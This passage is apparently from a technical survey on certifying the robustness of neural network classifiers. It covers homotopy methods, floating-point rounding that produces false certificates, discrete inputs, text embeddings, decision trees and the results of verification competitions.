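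Homotopy continuation solves a system of polynomial equations by starting from an easier system with known solutions and gradually changing it into the hard one. Alexandr and colleagues illustrate it with x³ − 1 = 0, whose three roots move to the roots of x³ − 4x² + 8x − 8 = 0, which are 2 and 1 ± √3i. Their certification algorithm applies the method to the distance problem:

1. For each rival class, write down the equations for the critical points of the distance to its tie with class c. By the result on nearest ties, the algorithm can ignore all other classes.
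2. Choose a start system G with known solutions, and blend it with the target system F as γ(1 − t)G + tF, where γ is a random complex number.
3. Follow every solution from t = 0 to t = 1 in small steps. Each step moves along the tangent of the path and then corrects the result with Newton's method.
4. Discard the endpoints that are not real, and keep the smallest distance over all rivals. The input is robust at every radius below that distance.

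The random γ keeps paths from colliding. Without it, changing x² − 1 into x² + 1 gives x² = 1 − 2t, so both roots reach zero at t = 1/2 and the tracker can't follow them separately. With a γ that isn't real, the roots go around each other without meeting.

For the parabola, the equations have degrees 2, 1 and 2, so they have at most four solutions. A standard start system gives four paths, three of which end at the critical points while the fourth diverges to infinity.

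Alexandr and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks with 8 inputs, two classes and 6 or 10 hidden units. It took an average of 0.03 to 0.05 seconds per input with squaring units and 4.5 to 5.8 seconds with cubing units. The cubic networks with 10 units were slightly faster than those with 6, although the formula for one hidden layer gives an ED degree of 765 for the larger networks and 189 for the smaller ones. The ED degree is thus only a rough guide to running time, perhaps because tracking paths that run off to infinity also takes time. Alexandr and colleagues describe scaling the method to substantially larger networks as a central challenge.

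### When the computed distance is too large

The algorithm is exact if it finds every critical point and the nearest boundary point is among them. Either condition can fail, and then the reported radius may be too large.

Numerical path tracking can lose a solution. If it lost the two nearer points on the parabola, it would report a radius of 1. *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic* (Breiding, Rose and Timme, 2020) provides a check for the software that Alexandr and colleagues use. The check puts a small box around each computed solution and applies an interval version of Newton's method, which produces a new box. If the new box lies inside the original, the original contains a true solution, and a further test shows that it contains only one. The check can also prove that a solution is real, whereas Alexandr and colleagues' procedure accepts any endpoint as real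 if its imaginary part is small enough.

Breiding and colleagues point out that certifying the solutions found doesn't rule out others unless an upper limit on their number is known. The ED degree can supply that limit. For example, the parabola has ED degree three, so three certified critical points must be all of them. For networks, the formulas give the degree for generic weights, and a trained network's actual degree may be lower. If it is, the number of certified points will be below the formula's value even when none are missing, so the count can't show whether all of them have been found.

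Another option is to control the error along each path. *Robust certified numerical homotopy tracking* (2011) describes the first completely rigorous algorithm for this. *Validated numerics for algebraic path tracking* (2024) compares a newer algorithm with the uncertified tracker in the software that Alexandr and colleagues use.

The second failure occurs at singular points, where the margin and its gradient are both zero. Take the margin x₂² − x₁³ and the input (−1, 0), where the margin is 1. The nearest boundary point is a cusp at (0, 0), at distance 1. The gradient there is zero, so the step from the input to the cusp is not a multiple of it, and the equations have no real solution. The published algorithm starts with an infinite radius and lowers it only when it finds a real solution, so it would certify this input at every radius, even though the point (0.1, 0), at distance 1.1, has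 the other label. A safe version must also compute the distance to any singular points. Singular points are rare in practice, since almost any change to the constant added to a logit removes them.

### Lightning self-attention

Polynomial logits also arise in lightning self-attention, a softmax-free form of the attention layer used in language models. Its input is a table X with d rows and t columns, one column per position in a sequence. The layer computes VX(XᵀAX), where V and A are weight matrices, so each output is a cubic polynomial in the N = dt input numbers. Alexandr and colleagues added a linear layer with two classes and computed the ED degree of the decision boundary for various shapes and ranks of the weight matrices.

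| Input numbers N | Generic cubic surface | Largest degree found for attention |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 | 39 |
| 6 | 189 | 143 |
| 8 | 765 | 479 |
| 9 | 1,533 | 895 |
| 10 | 3,069 | 1,155 |

The most restricted layers had much lower degrees. With one number per position and weights of rank 1, the degree was 7 for every sequence length tested. The degree also depends on how the inputs are arranged. With ten inputs, A of rank 2 and a V with two rows, the degree was 117 for five positions of two numbers each and 481 for two positions of five numbers each.

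Alexandr and colleagues got these counts by starting from one known solution, which they constructed by choosing a boundary point and then an input and weights that make it a solution. They varied the weights and the input along closed loops, which can carry one solution to another, until no new solutions appeared. This stopping rule is a heuristic, so a count could be too low. The calculations measure how hard the distance problem is for random weights, and don't certify any trained attention layer.

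### Exact answers for tanh and sigmoid

Tanh and the sigmoid involve the exponential function, so the boundary is no longer the solution set of a polynomial equation and the ED degree doesn't apply. No one knows whether an exact algorithm exists. Tarski proved that a program can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison, which covers polynomial networks. Whether a program can still do this when the exponential function is added has been an open question since the 1950s. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that this question is equivalent to whether an algorithm can verify all networks built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the function ln(ReLU(t) + 1). The equivalence is for networks that may use all four functions, so it doesn't show that verifying networks with tanh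 alone is as hard.

The answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Roughly, the conjecture is that exponentials satisfy no polynomial equations beyond those that follow from the ordinary rules for exponents. *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (Kojelis and Lutz, 2026) still describes it as a famous open problem.

A verifier is guaranteed to settle local robustness eventually unless the lowest margin in the L-infinity ball is exactly zero, meaning that two labels tie. If the margin is positive throughout the ball, interval bounds on smaller and smaller boxes eventually prove it. If the margin is negative somewhere, testing finer and finer grids eventually finds such a point. Both searches can run forever if the lowest margin is zero, because more precise arithmetic never confirms that a number is exactly zero.

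Allowing a tolerance removes this case. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a version of the problem in which the answer must be "yes" if some output comes within δ of the forbidden set, "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away, and can be either in between. Applied to the margin with δ = 0.01, "no" proves that the margin exceeds 0.01 throughout the ball, while "yes" shows only that it falls to 0.02 or lower somewhere. *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that this problem is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and most other common activations, even if no layer has more than six units. Verifying smooth networks with a tolerance is therefore in the same complexity class as verifying ReLU networks.

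### When to use bounds instead

A lower bound on the margin is often enough to rule out adversarial examples, and it doesn't require finding critical points. For the parabola, in the L-infinity ball of radius r around (0, 1), x₂ is at least 1 − r and x₁² is at most r². The margin is therefore at least 1 − r − r², which is positive for every r below 0.618. At radius 0.5, for example, the margin is at least 0.25. The L2 ball of the same radius lies inside the L-infinity ball, so the bound also certifies L2 radii below 0.618. To certify L2 radii between 0.618 and the true limit of 0.866, the user has to tighten the bounds, split the ball or do the exact calculation.

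Bounds are the natural choice for tanh and sigmoid networks, for large inputs, and for the L-infinity norm, which Alexandr and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover. With linear bounds on tanh, splitting the range of a unit's input tightens the two lines around the curve but never makes the unit exactly linear, so branch and bound is no longer guaranteed to finish after finitely many splits. The exact method is worth trying on a small polynomial network when bounds can't settle whether the network is robust at the chosen radius, or when the user needs the L2 robustness radius itself.

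## Rounding, discrete inputs and discontinuous models

The crossing theorem assumes continuous logits and a ball that contains every point between two inputs. A deployed classifier rarely meets these conditions exactly. Rounding makes its logits change in small jumps, and its inputs come from a finite set of numbers, brightness levels or words. Some models, such as decision trees, are discontinuous by design.

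If a model is not continuous, its label can change without the margin ever being zero, so a search that finds no zeros in the ball does not prove robustness. A positive lower bound on the margin over the whole ball still proves robustness, provided the bound holds for the margin the program actually computes.

### A change of label without a tie

Most programs run neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits and rounds every result to the nearest available number. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, so from 2^24 (16,777,216) to 2^25 it can represent only even whole numbers.

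Suppose a network has one input x and one ReLU unit, with a constant logit of 1.5 for the first class and a logit of ReLU(x + 2^24) − 2^24 for the second. In exact arithmetic, the second logit equals x for the inputs considered here, so the margin of the first class is 1.5 − x. In float32, x + 2^24 rounds to 2^24 for x from 0 to 1, and to 2^24 + 2 for x above 1 and below 3.

| x | Exact margin | Margin in float32 |
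|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The computed margin jumps from 1.5 to −0.5 just above x = 1 and is never zero between 0 and 3. A verifier that uses the exact margin finds that it is at least 0.3 throughout the ball of radius 0.3 around 0.9, and returns "robust". But the program gives 1.2, which is in that ball, the other label. The verdict is a *false certificate*, meaning that the deployed program changes its label within a ball reported as robust.

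A discrete version of the theorem still holds. The float32 numbers from one input to the other form a finite sequence, and if the labels at its ends differ, two adjacent numbers somewhere in the sequence must have different labels. Bisection finds such a pair, in this case 1 and the next float32 number above it, about 1.0000001.

### Barely robust images

Rounding errors in ordinary networks are far smaller than in this example, so they can change the label only at points where the exact margin is close to zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, prove that if a network is continuous, has a robust input of class c and doesn't assign c to every input, then some robust input has such a point in its ball.

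Let f(x) be the lowest margin of c in the ball around x. Moving x slightly moves the ball slightly, so f is continuous. It is positive at the robust input and negative at any input with another label. As in the crossing theorem, f therefore takes every value in between on the line joining the two inputs, including arbitrarily small positive values. An input with a tiny positive f is robust in exact arithmetic, but a rounding error larger than f can change the label of some point in its ball.

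Jia and Rinard look for these inputs by changing an image's brightness.

1. Multiply all pixels of a test image by a factor between 0 and 1. Use binary search to find two factors less than 10^−7 apart such that the verifier proves only the brighter image robust. Keep that image.
2. Run the verifier repeatedly to find the image in its ball with the lowest margin, to within 10^−7.
3. Make random changes of up to 2 × 10^−7 to patches of this second image, staying inside the ball and keeping the changes that lower the computed margin. Repeat up to 1,000 times or until the label changes.

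The last step works because tiny changes to the input make the rounding errors fluctuate almost at random. Jia and Rinard saw these fluctuations when they changed one pixel by at most 10^−6, even though no ReLU switched on or off.

They attacked MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, using 32 MNIST images with an L-infinity radius of 0.1 and 32 CIFAR-10 images with a radius of 2/255. They tried five ways of computing the network's convolutions for each image and found false certificates in 82 of the 320 cases.

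| Convolution method | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster but has larger rounding errors. So for the same weights and the same verdict, a certificate can be true or false depending on which library routine runs the network. The 238 failed attempts are weak evidence of safety, because in many of them the verifier timed out before the search got close enough to the boundary. The attack succeeded in all 35 cases where the computed margin in step 2 was below 8.3 × 10^−7.

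Rounding error is less likely to produce a false certificate when a verifier's bounds are looser. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the dimmed ones, because its lower bound is usually well below the true minimum. This slack doesn't protect against a malicious network, though. Jia and Rinard built one in which the winning class leads by only 10^−7 in exact arithmetic, and CROWN wrongly certified it for all five convolution methods.

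Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 does not guarantee that the claim is correct. In the one-input example, the exact boundary is 0.6 away from 0.9, but the program's label changes just beyond a distance of 0.1, so a radius that reached the exact boundary would have to shrink by more than 80 per cent.

### Unaltered test images

In *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) keep the test image fixed and adjust the radius. They move away from the image in steps of 10^−5, following the gradient of the network's local linear function, until the label changes. They then run the verifier on the ball whose L2 radius equals the distance to this adversarial example. On a tiny network that separates the digits 0 and 1 with a single hidden unit, β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 such balls. On a normally trained ten-class network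 with 100 hidden units, a mixed-integer solver wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671, or 16 per cent.

Some of these verdicts may be correct, because the computed distance is also rounded. If it is too small, the adversarial example is really just outside the ball. Jin and colleagues accepted computed distances in all their neural network experiments. For linear classifiers of MNIST digits, they also ran a stricter test, in which an upper limit on the true distance could not exceed the radius. Under this test, the highest success rate for any classifier fell from 23.24 to 0.16 per cent. The neural network counts of 53 and 1,531 could also be much lower under such a test.

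Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, removes this doubt by rechecking every counterexample in exact arithmetic. The paper targets a certifier that applies the Lipschitz test using exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The Lipschitz test usually underestimates the robustness radius, and this margin might have been enough to cover the network's rounding errors.

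It isn't. Murray's first search crosses the boundary from a test image with DeepFool and bisects back towards the image. It looks for two inputs so close to the boundary that the certifier accepts one of them at a radius equal to their distance, while the program gives them different labels. Murray stopped after finding 30 such pairs for each of three networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The radii depend on the number format:

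| Format | Radii of the false certificates (L2) |
|---|---|
| float16 | about 4 × 10^−4 to 9 × 10^−3 |
| float32 | about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6 |
| float64 | about 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15 |

The float32 radii are far too small to matter for images. A second search therefore used the usual evaluation radii for these networks, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, and considered only real test images and altered images that an ordinary image file can store. It found no false certificates, though it could have missed some. The result is plausible because most test images pass the Lipschitz test by much more than the rounding errors of a naturally trained float32 network.

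Rounding errors can be much larger if an attacker chooses the weights. Murray added a large constant to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect from the logits, as in the one-input example. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and biases don't affect Lipschitz constants, so the network is practically unchanged for the certifier. But the rounding errors become about a million times larger.

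| Network | Added constant | False certificates | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 million | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 million | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 370 | 7.9% |

These numbers are lower bounds because the search is incomplete. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't expose the manipulation. The origin of the weights therefore matters when judging a certificate. Rounding is unlikely to overturn a float32 certificate at a normal radius if the network was trained in good faith, but a certificate based on exact arithmetic gives little protection against a supplier who wants to deceive.

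### Adding rounding errors to the Lipschitz test

A larger Lipschitz constant can't solve the problem, because the computed margin can jump by a fixed amount between neighbouring inputs. Murray keeps the constant K for the exact margin and separately limits the gap between the exact and computed margins. Let E₀ be an upper limit on this gap at the original input x, and E an upper limit that holds throughout the ball. For any x′ in the ball of radius ε:

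1. The computed margin at x′ is at least the exact margin at x′ minus E.
2. The exact margin at x′ is at least the exact margin at x minus Kε.
3. The exact margin at x is at least the computed margin at x minus E₀.

The program therefore keeps its label throughout the ball if, for every rival class,

computed margin at x > Kε + E₀ + E.

The certifier calculates E₀ and E layer by layer. A single float32 operation has a relative error of at most 2^−24, plus a tiny absolute error for numbers near zero. A weighted sum of n terms has an error of at most about n × 2^−24 times the sum of the absolute values of its terms. Each layer adds its own rounding error and can multiply the error it receives by roughly the norm of its weight matrix. The certifier also checks that no value can exceed the largest float32 number, because these error limits would not hold if one did.

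In the one-input example, rounding in the hidden unit alone can shift the margin by about 1. At x = 0.9 and radius 0.3, certification requires a margin above 0.3 + 1 + 1 = 2.3, but the computed margin is 1.5, so the certifier rejects the input. It also rejected every counterexample from Murray's searches, and it certified nothing at the standard radii on the manipulated networks.

The drawback is that some robust inputs are no longer certified. The table shows the share of test inputs certified for float32 networks. HIGGS is a set of particle-physics measurements, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten letters and digits.

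| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | With rounding limits | With measured limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its inputs are long relative to the radius. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input numbers, while Kε grows with the radius. A typical CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST set, so rounding takes up a much larger part of the required margin. The size of the network doesn't explain the loss, since the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.2 percentage points.

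For the last column, the certifier also runs the network in float64. It measures how much the float32 values at x differ from the float64 values and how large the values in each layer are, instead of assuming the worst case. This recovers about half of the loss on CIFAR-10. In float16, the error limits are so large that the method certifies nothing.

Other verifiers allow for rounding too, but they can lose many more certifications by doing so. Murray compared the method with GPUPoly, which calculates linear bounds and adds an allowance for rounding at every multiplication. On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly's share of images both correctly classified and certified fell from 41.26 to 3.00 per cent, even though the comparison used a lenient setting that undercounts float32 errors. The share for Murray's method fell from 35.95 to 27.52 per cent. GPUPoly also had the easier task, because it only had to certify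 an L-infinity ball inside the L2 ball used for Murray's method.

### Which program the proof covers

Rounding affects the verifier's calculation as well as the network's. Jin and colleagues recommend the standard remedy, interval arithmetic that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval always contains the exact result. This reduced the success rate of their attack on random linear classifiers to zero.

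Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, use such intervals in JET, a solver that can run on graphics processors. They tested it on nine of the competition networks built from logical formulas. α,β-CROWN, with its attacks switched off, and the graphics-processor version of the verifier PyRAT both wrongly reported that the same two networks had no counterexample. JET found counterexamples for both networks but timed out on the other seven. The version of PyRAT that rounds outwards finished only one. Rounding may explain the wrong verdicts, but the experiment doesn't rule out programming errors.

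Outward rounding guarantees that the interval contains the exact result, but the deployed program's result can still be outside it. In 64-bit arithmetic, (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 is 1, while (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 is 0. A verifier that adds in the first order gets an interval containing only 1, but a program that adds in the second order returns 0. Szász and colleagues point out that parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next, so the same input may not always get the same label. They define such a program as robust if every output with a nonzero probability favours the original class or ties. They also built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and misbehave only in a chosen environment, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

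Murray's error limits hold for any order of addition, but they assume the program rounds each operation separately to the nearest representable number. Hardware that combines several operations may not round this way, and neither the theory nor the experiments cover methods such as Winograd convolution. Jia and Rinard ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. Without that information, a user can't tell whether a certificate applies to the program in use.

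Jia and Rinard also suggest making the network's arithmetic coarser. If all activations are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact weighted sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. If s₀s₁ is more than twice the largest rounding error, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum on any hardware. The network is then a step function, so the verifier has to model the steps and can't rely on continuity.

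### Images with 256 brightness levels

An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the classifier usually divides it by 255. Valid values are therefore 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. A proof that a whole ball is robust covers every valid image in it, but an adversarial example in the ball may not be a valid image. Suppose an image has one pixel, x, and the margin is |x − 0.5| − 0.001, which a ReLU network can compute. The classifier chooses the second class when x is between 0.499 and 0.501. The nearest valid values are 127/255 ≈ 0.498 and 128/255 ≈ 0.502, both in the first class. A verifier can correctly find an adversarial example between them, even though the classifier doesn't give any image file the second label.

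With more than one pixel, even a narrow pocket can contain valid images. For example, with two pixels and the margin |x₁ − x₂| − 0.001, the second class occupies a strip only 0.0014 wide, but it contains all 256 valid images whose two pixels are equal.

Rounding an adversarial example to the nearest valid image moves each pixel value by at most 1/510. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so rounding can move it by an L2 distance of up to 0.109. The normally trained network studied by Paiton and colleagues changed its label for many images within that distance, so rounding can change an image as much as the attack does. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding rarely affects a simple attack that changes pixels by 0.1, but that it matters for their own attack, which makes much smaller changes. They round the result, search nearby valid images if rounding has undone the attack, and only then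 judge whether the attack succeeded.

Many other attacks omit it. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, tested 20 publicly available tools and found that 14 had a lower success rate after rounding. The rate fell by more than 50 percentage points for eight of them, and from 100 to 10 per cent in the worst cases. Only one of the 14 could avoid the problem through its settings. A reported adversarial example is therefore convincing only if it still changes the label after it is saved as an image file and reloaded.

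Discrete pixels can also make verification easier. Rounding the radius of an L-infinity ball around a valid image down to a multiple of 1/255 doesn't change which valid images the ball contains. Le and Cao's radius of 0.007 allows each pixel to change by only one level, so a verifier could check a radius of 1/255 instead, which is little more than half as large. Mixed-integer programming can give an exact answer about valid images by requiring every pixel level to be a whole number, which adds one integer variable per pixel.

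The discrete version of the crossing theorem applies here too. We can turn one valid image into another by changing one pixel at a time by one level, always towards the second image. Every image on this route is valid and no farther from the first image than the second one is. If the first and last images have different labels, so do some two consecutive images on the route, which differ by only one level in one pixel.

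### Text and embeddings

A text classifier replaces each token (a word or part of a word) with a list of numbers called its embedding. The rest of the network is normally continuous in these numbers, so the line between two embedded sentences with different labels crosses a decision boundary. But only finitely many points in the embedding space are embeddings of tokens, so the point where the line crosses the boundary may not correspond to any text.

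A ball in this space can also be too small to contain any other sentence. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) certifies a small toxic-comment classifier against changes to the embeddings. At an L-infinity radius of 0.0001, it certifies 59 per cent of the comments. Dropping one letter from a word typically moves its embedding farther than that, so the certificate doesn't cover an ordinary typing error. At 0.001 the ball reaches the closest synonyms, but the certified share falls to 26 per cent. Thapliyal treats these comparisons as a rough guide, partly because the ball lets every token shift at once, while a typing error changes only one word.

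*NLP Verification* (2024) calls the mismatch the embedding gap and proposes starting from sentences. The method embeds a sentence and several rewordings, encloses their embeddings in a geometric shape, and verifies the whole shape. A proof then covers these rewordings and any others whose embeddings fall inside. *NLP Verification* estimates how many others do by generating new rewordings and checking whether their embeddings are in the shape. If verification fails, the counterexample may still be a point that matches no text, so the user has to test actual sentences before concluding that the classifier is vulnerable.

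### Hard thresholds and decision trees

A decision tree compares one input number at a time with a threshold and assigns a label at the end of each branch. Suppose a tree gives the second class if x₁ > 1 and x₂ ≤ 0.5, and the first class otherwise. If the chosen class scores 1 and the other scores 0, the margin of the first class is either 1 or −1. The label changes between (0.2, −0.3) and (1.2, −0.3), but the margin is never zero. A verifier that searched only for zeros of the margin would therefore wrongly report that (0.2, −0.3) is robust at every radius.

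The regions of the two labels still meet even when the logits are discontinuous. Moving from x towards an input with another label leads to a point with both labels arbitrarily close to it, as in the proof that no classifier is robust at every input. For discontinuous models, the decision boundary therefore has to be defined as the set of inputs that have more than one label arbitrarily close to them. If the logits are continuous, every such input is a tie.

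For a single tree, the exact distance to another class is easy to calculate. Each branch ends in a box, and the distance to a box depends only on the coordinates outside its limits. From (0.2, −0.3), x₁ must rise above 1 to reach the second class, while x₂ is already below 0.5, so the robustness radius is 0.8. The ball of radius 0.8 is robust because the tree assigns (1, −0.3) to the first class, but every larger ball contains an adversarial example. When many trees vote, a region is the overlap of one box from each tree, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

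A neural network can also contain hard thresholds, which are units that output 1 for a positive input and 0 otherwise. A search that moves from region to region then has to compare the labels on both sides of every threshold and also look for ties inside each region. Interval bounds need almost no change. If the input of a threshold unit can have either sign, its output lies between 0 and 1, and the calculation continues as usual.

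Replacing each threshold with a steep ramp makes the network continuous, but a proof that the new network is robust may not hold for the original. Suppose the margin is 0.5 minus the output of a threshold unit that switches from 0 to 1 just above x = 1. If the unit is replaced by a ramp that rises from 0 at x = 1 to 1 at x = 1.01, the margin reaches zero only at x = 1.005. A verifier would correctly prove the new network robust at x = 0.9 with radius 0.104, since that ball ends at 1.004, but the original network changes its label just above 1.

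## Checking a verifier's answer

When a verifier reports "not robust", it also returns an input that anyone can test. A "robust" verdict covers infinitely many inputs and usually comes with nothing to test, so the user needs other evidence that the verifier works correctly.

### Replaying a counterexample

To check a "not robust" verdict, run the deployed program on the reported input.

1. Calculate the distance between the reported input and the original. It must not exceed the radius, and every value must lie in the permitted range. If the classifier reads image files, save the reported input as a file and reload it before measuring.
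2. Run the program on both inputs and compare the labels.
3. Check whether the margin is zero. If it is, look for an input with another label slightly past the tie, while staying inside the ball.

Even a small tolerance in step 1 can reverse the verdict. In network A, the L-infinity robustness radius at (0.2, −0.3) is 0.55, so the ball of radius 0.5499 is robust. The point (0.7501, 0.2501) has a margin of −0.0002 and therefore a different label, but it is 0.5501 from the center. A tool that lets inputs exceed the radius by 0.0002 would accept it as a counterexample.

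The result of step 2 can depend on the machine. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report counterexamples that were valid on one machine but not on another because of rounding. A counterexample that fails on the deployed program doesn't show that this program changes its label. But if it fails because of rounding, the margin is close to zero somewhere in the ball, so a "robust" verdict from a tool that ignores rounding would also be unreliable.

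A valid counterexample can still be harmless if the new label is a reasonable reading of the altered image. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, examined how often this happens with α,β-CROWN. In place of a human expert, they used a group of other classifiers and accepted any label that about 30 per cent of them assigned. By this standard, the new label was acceptable for 48 of 695 counterexamples on one MNIST network and 12 of 615 on one CIFAR-10 network. Checking the same images by hand raised the numbers to 79 and 35, or about 11 and 6 per cent. They then set the verifier to ignore any label that met the classifier group's standard for the original image, which reduced the share of harmless counterexamples on the MNIST network to about 3 per cent.

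### How the verification competition settles disagreements

In the annual competition for verifiers, the organisers replay counterexamples in a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and use the network outputs it computes instead of those the tool reported. If one tool reports that a property holds and another that it is violated, the second tool counts as right only if it supplies a valid counterexample. Under the published rules, one valid counterexample overrides any number of opposing verdicts, although Troxell and colleagues describe the competition as using a majority vote when numerical tolerances cause disagreement.

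With the competition's penalty for wrong answers, guessing gains points on average only if more than 93.75 per cent of the guesses are right.

Kaulen and colleagues calculated the 2025 results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed the specification by up to 10^−6. With the tolerance, 433 "holds" verdicts changed from correct to wrong. Of these, 382 came from SobolBox, which reports "holds" when sampling and optimisation find no violation, without proving that none exists. Only fifth and sixth place changed in the ranking.

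The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. A tool still gets full points if its input is valid and the recomputed output misses the required condition by at most 10^−4, but its counterexample can't make another tool's proof count as wrong. Suppose a query asks about network A at radius 0.54996, where the lowest margin in the ball is 0.00008. A tool that reports the corner with this margin as a counterexample and a tool that proves the ball robust both get full points, although only the proof is correct. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It makes the scoring reproducible, but the reference program also rounds, so borderline cases can still depend on which program runs the network.

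The table shows regular-track results for nine of the tools. The 2025 scores are without tolerance, and the wrong answers for that year are given both without and with tolerance. Scores aren't comparable between years, because each set of problems was worth up to 100 points and the track had 16 sets in 2025 and 24 in 2026.

| Tool | 2025 score | 2025 wrong answers | 2026 score | 2026 solved, of 3,373 | 2026 wrong answers |
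|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 0 / 0 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 0 / 2 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 5 / 17 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 0 / 19 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 2 / 20 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 0 / 0 | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 55 / 437 | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
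| Agate | – | – | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The wrong answers include missing or invalid counterexamples, so a verifier with many wrong answers hasn't necessarily given false proofs. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, and it came second with no recorded wrong answers.

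However, a clean record is limited evidence. If every tool misses a counterexample, a false "holds" verdict earns the same 10 points as a true one. The organisers can detect such errors only with problems whose answers they already know. One such set in the 2026 competition, SoundnessBench, has 60 problems, some with counterexamples designed to be hard for standard attacks to find.

### VeriStress-GT

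Troxell and colleagues built a larger collection of problems with known answers, VeriStress-GT, and ran five verifiers on 225 of them. The input is robust in every one. Besides the polynomial and corner problems described earlier, the collection uses constructions such as these:

- Two units have inputs t and 0.2 − t. The two inputs can't both be negative, and the larger is always at least 0.1. A margin equal to the larger output is therefore positive everywhere, but bounds that treat the units separately give only zero.
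- The difference ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s − 1) is never negative, because both units depend on the same s. The margin is a positive constant plus an average of such differences.
- The function ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b) is zero whenever x is between a and b. If every input number first passes through such a function, the rest of the network receives the same values throughout the ball, however large it is.
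- Each layer shrinks differences between inputs. With a factor of 0.9 per layer, ten layers leave at most 35 per cent of the original difference, and the margin is large enough to absorb it.

Another 31 problems use ReLU networks for which Troxell and colleagues calculated the exact L-infinity radius by mixed-integer programming. The ball's radius ranges from half of that value to more than 99.9 per cent of it.

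Some labels are more certain than others. For the 22 polynomial problems, one boundary point lies just outside the ball, and the label is correct only if no other part of the boundary enters the ball. Troxell and colleagues checked this with a numerical search from 50 random starting points, rejecting a problem if the search found a margin smaller than 0.001 in absolute value, but such a search can't prove the label correct. The exact-radius labels depend on the accuracy of the mixed-integer solver. The labels for the other 172 problems have mathematical proofs.

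The verifiers had 600 seconds per problem on a server with 32 processor cores. This setup probably put tools designed for graphics processors at a disadvantage.

| Verifier | Robust (correct) | Not robust (false) | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
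| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Eight of the 773 definite verdicts were false. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. For example, several verifiers returned "not robust" for balls whose radius was 0.999 times the exact radius. In network A, the lowest margin in such a ball is 0.0011, so a tolerance of about that size would produce the same error. Replaying the counterexample without a tolerance would normally reveal the error.

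A smaller gap to the boundary can also cause timeouts. In a separate test with polynomial networks and a 300-second limit, α,β-CROWN solved all five problems when the known boundary point was 0.005 outside the ball, but only one of five when it was 0.0001 outside.

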